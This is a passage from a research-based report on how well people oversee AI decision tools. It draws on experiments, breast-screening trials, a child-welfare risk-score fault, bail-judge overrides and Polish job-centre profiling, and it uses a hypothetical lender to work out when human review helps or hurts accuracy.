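| Fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 55% | 73% | 69% | No | Yes |
| Bird pictures, accuracy | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Severe valve disease, share caught | 79.4% | 100% | 83.8% | No | Yes |
| Heart sounds, last block, accuracy | Above 58% | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

The right test of human oversight depends on whether the person or the system would otherwise decide alone. A hospital where law or professional duty requires a doctor to decide needs to know whether the AI makes the doctor's decisions better or worse. A lender that could let its software decide alone needs to know whether adding a loan officer improves on the software's decisions. The lender can't learn this from a study that reports only the gain over unaided people.

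A reviewer may also be worth having in case the AI fails, even if they lower accuracy while it works. The heart-sound figures give a rough estimate of how often it would have to fail, if we assume that an AI either works as it did in the first block or fails as it did in the last, and that all errors are equally serious. The reviewers lose about 9 right answers per 100 while the AI works and gain 58 while it is broken, so they raise average accuracy only if it is broken more than about 13% of the time. During a breakdown, they would do even better with the AI switched off. Keeping reviewers in case of failure is worthwhile when the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they add.

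### Results pooled over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure called Hedges' g. People working with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

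The result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating the people by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, as with the birds, and that people who are poor at it tend to override the AI when they shouldn't, as with the hotel reviews.

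For the lender, this strengthens the argument for sending the officer only the files on which the software has low confidence. But the support is only indirect, because the experiments compared averages over whole tasks and did not sort cases by the AI's confidence.

The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations of a person and an AI lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain could not be distinguished from zero. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. These showed a slight gain, which was also within the range of chance.

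Older systems may account for some of the average loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. However, a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), still found a loss. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI performed 0.53 better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better of people or AI alone. They did better where people and AI divided the work.

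The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments measured the AI by itself. Those that did may be unusual. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two nearly separate bodies of evidence support the same conclusion.

Participants may have had too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions that gave participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. With feedback, the human–AI combination was 0.12 above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below without feedback. Neither figure was clearly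 different from zero, and the evidence that feedback explains the difference is tentative.

The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. Plausibly, explanations persuade people whether or not they are sound, until people see how often the AI is wrong. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the difference may have other causes. The lender would also get little feedback, because a loan can take years to default and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

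All these averages count errors equally. A reviewer who makes five easy decisions wrong but prevents one disaster lowers the accuracy score, yet may still be worth employing. This is the main reason the pooled loss doesn't rule out human review where some errors are catastrophic.

### Showing reviewers the system's doubt

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that showing people the AI's confidence, which might help them tell when it is wrong, made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. That average covers very different kinds of displays, and some individual experiments found gains.

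In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to name the plant or animal in 32 pictures. People were right 36% of the time before any help, 52% with a ranked list of the AI's suggestions, and 57% when the list also showed the AI's probability for each suggestion. Showing the probabilities also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Yet they would have been right 59% of the time if they had always taken the AI's first suggestion.

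Doubt expressed in words can change behaviour more than doubt expressed as a number. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered questions, some with the help of a language model's replies. When replies opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because fewer people accepted wrong replies, though some still did. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

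Small differences in wording matter elsewhere too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various openings:

| Opening of the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

A designer who replaced "pretty sure" with "fairly sure" would probably consider it a change of style. The list also shows why wording cannot make up for poor calibration. When a system fails to flag an error, it expresses certainty, and most people will then rely on the wrong answer.

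People also infer confidence when a model expresses none. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's answer and explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to the answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

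The researchers then had the models write explanations worded to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model's internal probabilities may therefore contain useful information about its errors that readers never receive. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers themselves, so they depended on the tone of the explanations. A loan officer who has the applicant's bank statements depends less on tone.

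### What people do when the system hands over a case

The mathematics of escalation treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, and simulations usually assume that people decide an escalated case as they would have without any AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their system sorts photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and many of the photographs contain no animal. Passing people only the 1% of photographs that are hardest for it to sort would cut their work from about 302 hours a month to three.

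The experiment used 80 of those hard pictures, chosen so that the system was right about half of them. Each of 198 online participants judged 20 pictures under each of four conditions:

- no message
- a message that the AI had deferred
- the AI's prediction
- both the message and the prediction

People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred and 58.4% when told nothing. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. When the prediction was wrong, people who saw it without being told that the AI had deferred were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

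Showing people the AI's prediction did more harm than good because the pictures that the AI misclassified were also harder for people. Without the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the AI had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had not. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so seeing its prediction could correct few of them. When the AI was wrong, people were unsure and its prediction easily misled them.

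A trial with clinicians gave a less encouraging result for telling people that the AI defers to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI gave each patient separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have several of these or none. For one group, the researchers hid the scores that were wrong and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The table shows the results for the conditions where the AI's score was wrong or withheld.

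| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments, as a share of cases without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of cases with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores removed the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw a wrong score, even though the researchers had made them confirm that a deferral was not evidence about whether the patient had the disease. They may still have taken it to mean "probably not", or they may have focused on the conditions that did have a score. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. The second group also contained more physicians and older people, so familiarity may not explain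 the difference.

The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. In this disease, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one. The arrangement was also better than any real one, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score. A real system would still show the errors it was confident about, and accuracy in this trial was 50% when wrong scores were shown.

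The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. In the Serengeti test, each picture had one question, and the AI either deferred on it or did not, whereas the clinicians had to combine partial advice on three conditions. All the Serengeti participants had also heard about the AI beforehand, so the experiment had no group that was unaware of it. A manager setting an escalation threshold should therefore measure the reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases with the actual message on screen.

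### Cases without a warning

When a system marks some cases as doubtful, people may assume that the rest are safe. If so, escalation makes unflagged errors harder to catch, even when someone checks them. The Serengeti experiment provides some tentative evidence of this. The AI had deferred on every picture, but the researchers did not tell participants this, and they assigned the pictures to the four conditions at random. People were 3.5 points less accurate on pictures without a message than on those marked as deferred.

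Bondi and colleagues think the mark made people concentrate harder, but its absence may equally have made them relax, and the experiment's design cannot separate the two effects. The experiment also included no pictures on which the AI was confident, so it does not show how closely people would check a confident mistake. The heart-sound experiment comes closer to testing this, because its AI gave wrong answers with no sign of doubt, and few people noticed that anything had changed.

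Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Signal detection theory, used earlier to score a model's confidence, also describes a reviewer looking for errors. It has separate measures for how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones and how readily they object.

Return to the lender's 920 unescalated files, 18 of which are wrong. Suppose that reading a file leaves the officer with some degree of suspicion. For the 902 right decisions, suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the 18 wrong ones, the curve has the same width and an average of 2. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the officer's sensitivity, d′. The officer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain line, and the line with the lowest expected loss is

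d′/2 + ln(R/K)/d′,

where R is the number of right decisions for every wrong one, and K is the number of mistaken objections that would be as bad as one missed error.

| How the officer sets the line | Line | Errors caught, of 18 | Right decisions challenged, of 902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if half the files were wrong, K = 1 | 1.00 | 15 | 143 |
| Knowing how rare errors are, K = 20 | 1.46 | 13 | 65 |
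| Knowing how rare errors are, K = 1 | 2.96 | 3 | 1 |

The officer is equally skilled in all three rows. In the last row, they miss 15 of the 18 errors because they have adapted sensibly to conditions where nearly every file is fine and a mistaken objection counts as much as a missed error. In the middle row, five out of six objections are mistaken. An officer whose colleagues complain about such objections will soon start to behave as in the last row, regardless of the lender's policy on how serious errors are.

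The table also shows why an objection should lead to a second look. If the officer's verdict replaced the software's, the line in the first row would increase the number of wrong decisions from 18 to 146.

The shift also appears in experiments. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in artificial pictures of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Experiments in which an AI is wrong half the time, as it was over the whole heart-sound test, may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors when the AI is rarely wrong.

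People catch fewer errors as a watch goes on. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, an effect psychologists call vigilance decline. It can come from a higher line, lower sensitivity or both. If tiredness halves the officer's d′ to 1 while the line stays at 1.46, the officer catches 6 errors instead of 13 and still makes 65 mistaken objections. Reminding the officer to be stricter would lower the line but not restore the lost sensitivity.

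A system that is nearly always right is harder to supervise because its errors are so rare. Schlicker and colleagues add that people who rely on such a system for a long time may also lose some of the skill needed to catch its errors.

### Recommendations that discriminate

Some faults cannot be seen in any single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one built to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected them.

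The professionals may have agreed with the discriminatory advice or failed to recognise it as discriminatory. Discrimination is hard to recognise when reading one file at a time. Suppose the lender's software refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each refusal can come with a reason, such as a short employment record or a missed payment, and an officer who checks the reason will find that it is true. The pattern appears only when someone compares a few hundred decisions from both districts.

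## Medical trials in which software decides which cases need a clinician

Breast screening is one of the few fields in which researchers can compare large numbers of expert decisions with what happened afterwards. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. If they miss a cancer, it often comes to light before her next screening appointment, and doctors call it an interval cancer. Cancer registries record these cases, so a programme can count many of its misses without rereading scans. Software can also sort the scans by score, which lets researchers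 test whether people can safely read fewer of them.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, which is the standard procedure. In the other, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software failed to score 368 scans, which went through the standard procedure.

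The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the scan without them. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

The table combines the screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

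| | With AI, one or two readers | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI procedure would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore makes an increase of more than about three interval cancers per 10,000 women unlikely, but it does not prove that AI reduces them.

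Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some of those cancers would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the usual concern. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100 cases.

At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports reducing two readers to one but provides much weaker evidence for removing radiologists entirely. American radiologists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) question whether the results apply in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each scan, leaving no second reading to eliminate.

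### How many cancers had low scores

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) is an interim safety analysis that gives results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
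| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have skipped three-quarters of the scans and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. A programme short of radiologists might accept this, but a reader who did not know the scores might have found more than six cancers in those scans. A single radiologist read each of them, knowing that the software considered it low-risk. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence readers, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

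Interval cancers give some idea of what both the software and the radiologists miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) reports the software's scores on a ten-point scale for 1,254 past cancers. Of the 949 cancers found at screening, 26 (3%) had scores of 1 to 7, compared with 109 of the 305 interval cancers (36%). Some interval cancers were not yet visible on the earlier scan, but Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs there.

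Software can therefore look safer than it is if researchers test it only on cancers that radiologists found. An update can also look like a bigger improvement than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of a program. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. A hospital that judged the update by its agreement with radiologists would see clear progress, even though the software was no better at flagging cancers that radiologists miss.

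Some women need a clinician's attention even when their score is low. Of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9 in the interim analysis, 114 were recalled because they had reported a symptom, such as a lump. The score is based on the image alone, so a programme that left low-score scans unread would need another way for these women to reach a clinician.

At the other end of the scale, the radiologists mostly protected women from false alarms. They recalled 416 of the women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. Automatically recalling everyone with that score would have brought in another 2,459 women for tests. But radiologists can also dismiss a correct warning. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies ran the same version of the software on old scans and found that 45% of interval cancers had the top score on scans that radiologists had cleared. *AI software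 as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a design in which a high AI score sends a scan to a joint meeting of radiologists even if neither reader selected it. This adds human review when the software and the readers disagree, rather than removing it when the score is low.

### Risk scores and uncertainty

The score in the Swedish trial ranks scans by how likely the woman is to have cancer, not by how uncertain the software is. The two are closely related at the low end, where a low risk of cancer means a low chance that "no cancer" is wrong. But at the high end, an unmistakable tumour and a doubtful shadow can both score 10, although only the shadow is a hard case. A low score can also be misleading when the image is unfamiliar. A scan from a new type of machine may score low because the software does not recognise the signs of cancer in it, and the score would not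 alert the radiologist to the problem.

MASAI therefore shows that software can direct radiologists to the scans where cancer is most common, but not that it can identify its own mistakes. The lender needs software with that second ability when it leaves 920 files unread.

The trial also changed three things at once: the number of readers, their knowledge of the risk score and the marks on the image. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Removing that reader from most scans should have reduced the number of cancers detected, so the scores and marks probably more than made up for the loss. The trial cannot show how much the sorting and the marks each contributed, because no group had the sorting without the marks.

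Other methods try to measure uncertainty separately. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added such a measure to a learning-to-defer system. For fluid around the lung, their system passed 36% of patients to experts instead of 69%, with the same combined score for missed cases and false alarms. They tested it on existing records, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

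### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, propose a system closer to the lender's. Their software gives each mammogram a risk score between 0 and 1 and applies two cut-offs. It classes scans below the lower cut-off as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious. If a radiologist is about to clear a patient whose scan was classed as suspicious, a "safety net" warns them. Scores in between count as uncertain, and the radiologist decides those cases without seeing the software's output. The system measures confidence by how far the risk score is from the middle and makes no separate estimate of uncertainty.

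The researchers simulated this arrangement on past scans from the German screening programme. The table shows results for two screening sites whose scans were not used to develop the software.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | Scans correctly classed as normal by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
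| Referral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The software was worse than the average radiologist when it decided every case, but the two together did better than either alone. The theory of escalation predicts this when the software is more accurate than people on the cases it keeps. In the last row, the lower cut-off lets the software clear more scans, and the gain in cancers caught disappears. Even in the main setting, Leibig and colleagues set the lower cut-off where the software's sensitivity on the tuning data was 97%, so about 3% of the cancers in that data fell below it. If nobody reads the scans below the cut-off, those cancers become unflagged errors.

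The simulation had several limitations. It assumed that radiologists accepted every confident classification, right or wrong. It compared the system with one radiologist, although the German programme uses two and holds a meeting to settle disagreements. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation could not count it as an error if the software cleared a woman whose cancer both radiologists had missed. Vara, the company that employed several of the researchers, paid for the study. Leibig and colleagues propose that radiologists should still confirm the software's "normal" reports, which would save less time than leaving those scans unread.

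### Learning when the clinician is more reliable

CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, also uses information about the clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is designed to work with a diagnostic program that a hospital has already bought and can't modify. It needs the program's score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates how often the program and the clinician are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. CoDoC then sends each new case to whichever has done better at that score.

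A hospital can adjust how much weight CoDoC gives a missed cancer relative to a false alarm. Because cancers are rare, the estimates at any one score are based on few cases, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores.

CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer whose only information about a new case is the program's score. It therefore treats two patients with the same score alike, even when a doctor would find one much easier to diagnose than the other.

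Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. They report that CoDoC, with the usual two readers judging the cases it deferred, produced 25% fewer false positives than those readers alone, caught as many cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The rates in their results table imply a somewhat smaller reduction in false positives of about a fifth, since the share of healthy women cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%.

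The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays for tuberculosis with five commercial programs. With three of them, CoDoC outperformed both the program and the clinician, with 5–15% fewer false positives. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule that used the program's score to decide when to defer could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital therefore has to check a program's score against its own clinicians' past decisions before using the score to escalate cases.

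The British test counted cancers that appeared over more than three years, while the German data left out interval cancers. A single radiologist caught 63% of cancers in the first and 87% in the second. Much of that gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as a miss, though the women and the clinics also differed. An organisation that compares error rates from different sources needs to know how long the follow-up lasted in each.

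Both studies used verdicts clinicians had given in their ordinary work, before any software selected their cases. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings for CoDoC as hypothetical. Radiologists who read only the scans a program passes to them may behave differently, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did when they saw a message that the AI had deferred.

### Software that gives a result by itself

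Diabetic eye screening has gone further than mammography in letting software give results without a specialist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs for damage from diabetes and gives a result without an eye doctor. Clinic staff take the photographs, and the program first checks whether they are clear enough. Staff retake unclear photographs or refer the patient to a specialist. Once the photographs are clear enough, the program either refers the patient or recommends another test in a year.

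The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. The program could give a result for 96% of patients. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those without it.

The quality check is a limited kind of self-assessment because it identifies photographs that the program can't read, but not clear ones that it misreads. About 13 of every 100 patients with the disease would get a negative result, and no specialist would look at their eyes until the next test, if they came back for it. The program may still be an improvement for patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination, but it has to meet a much higher standard for those who would have seen a specialist.

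### Conditions for removing a reader

The Swedish result depended on a fairly stable setting. One centre read all the scans, which came from one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too heavily on the software if they learn that it is usually safe, and recommend that any programme using it monitor its performance.

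A program that performs well on old scans can still need adjustment on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 scans from the British National Health Service. The software caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and cleared slightly fewer healthy women. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift and had to reset the threshold. If the software had already been deciding which scans to leave unread, the old threshold would have selected the wrong number of them.

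Occasional spot checks are not enough to monitor the unread cases. At the rate in the Swedish interim analysis, a radiologist would have to reread about 15,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 to have a 95% chance of finding even one more detectable cancer. A cancer registry makes monitoring manageable because it covers every woman and records missed cancers once they are diagnosed. But this takes years. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026.

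These trials provide a good argument for replacing the second of two expert readers with software when cases change slowly, somebody follows up every person, and the error rate among low-risk cases is known. The argument for replacing the only reader rests mainly on simulations and on uses such as eye screening, where the alternative may be no examination.

The lender can meet these conditions only for the loans it approves, since it never learns which refusals were wrong. To measure how often its software wrongly refuses applicants, it would have to approve a random sample of those the software would refuse and accept the losses on the ones who do not repay.

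## Records of human overrides in public services, courts and work with AI agents

In experiments, researchers decide what reviewers see and how long they have. Records from offices that use decision software every day show how often staff overrode it while they had other cases waiting and answered to a supervisor. These records are harder to interpret than experimental results because in most of them nobody knows which decisions were wrong.

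### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which software computes from public records on the family, such as earlier child-welfare contacts and criminal history. For each child, the software predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home and whether someone will report the family again. The worker sees the highest score for any child on either prediction. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

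Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros for families that did have a history, so some of the scores were wrong. This accident created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have run themselves. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 referrals to compare the scores workers saw with recalculated scores that they should have seen.

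As a crude form of self-assessment, the software showed no score when it had too little information about a family, which happened in 7.5% of referrals. But it could not distinguish a false zero from the record of a family with no history, so it displayed the faulty scores like any others.

| Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Cases with a "mandatory" label shown in error | 57% |
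| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, all other cases | About 30% |

Workers were therefore less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The social workers' later decisions support this. In the 11–15 range, they opened a service case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Among cases that should have had a mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

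The workers could do this because they had information the software lacked. They had heard the caller's account, and they could look up the family in the county's data system, where the history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped but could not test each explanation separately.

These results do not show that the workers realised the software was broken. They saw the score but not its inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have discovered the fault if they had seen both. The workers did not ignore the score, although ignoring it and judging every case from the records would have produced a similar pattern. They screened in about 45% of all cases both before and after the launch, but the share screened in among cases that the correct model rated as mandatory rose from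 58% to 71%. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

The fault was also fairly mild, since most of the scores on the screen were right or nearly right. Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and they clearly discounted the high ones only at the top of the scale. The benchmark is the score that the software should have shown, which is itself a fallible forecast. A family that scores just below the mandatory line may well need an investigation, so the 57% figure does not mean that workers were wrong in 57% of the mislabelled cases. The study also does not show whether workers were right to close 29% of the cases that the correct model rated as mandatory, because those cases were not investigated.

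### Judges who override risk scores

Studies of bail decisions come closer to measuring whether overrides are right. In much of the United States, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a recommendation to release or detain and a computed risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what happened when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode these recommendations.

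As with the lender's refused applicants, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues solve this problem by comparing judges. The court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of defendants has risk scores below a cut-off. One judge releases 80% of this group, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and the rate is 13%. If the trend continues, an algorithm that releases everyone below the cut-off would have a misconduct rate of 14%. The researchers set the cut-off so that the algorithm releases the same share of all defendants as the judge it is compared with. If the misconduct rate among the people that judge released is 16%, the judge's overrides have added two percentage points to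 the misconduct rate. Because the release rates match, a judge is not penalised for wanting fewer people in jail.

Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it would have done and 10% did better; nearly 70% of all judges chose no better than a coin toss. The estimates depend on extending a trend to people whom judges detained, but the results were similar with several ways of drawing the trend and different definitions of misconduct.

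The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator could not have told them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

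These findings are compatible with those from Allegheny County, though they look very different. The call workers had the information that the fault had removed from the score, so many of their overrides restored what the model would have predicted with correct data. The bail algorithm was working as designed, so a judge could improve on it only by knowing something else that predicted misconduct. The studies also used different standards, since De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions mainly with a corrected score and Angelova and colleagues compared them with estimated outcomes. An analysis of outcomes in Allegheny County might also find that many overrides of correct scores were mistakes.

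The court results give the lender a reason to evaluate its loan officers individually. Letting all of them override the software would probably make decisions worse if most resembled the typical judge, but forbidding overrides would prevent the few who can improve on the software's decisions from doing so.

Judges' willingness to override algorithmic recommendations also changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates, which overrides are supposed to improve, hardly changed.

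The form of the software's output also affects judges' decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a period when bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an account of algorithms and bail, that adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that judges may expect less blame for a release that goes badly if they followed the system's advice than if they went against it. If so, some judges who agree with a recommendation have not been persuaded by the prediction behind it.

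### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's public employment service introduced a tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, by their supposed employment potential. The profile determined what help they could apply for. The tool put about a third of them in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal.

Counsellors could change the profile the computer assigned, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of them (49.3%) had done so at least once, so ignorance of the option cannot explain the low rate for that half. The system may have discouraged changes, because counsellors had to type in a justification for each one and the software warned them that it recorded every change,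 which the ministry could then inspect. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. That December, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. With so little time, a counsellor would often have had no basis for disagreeing with the result.

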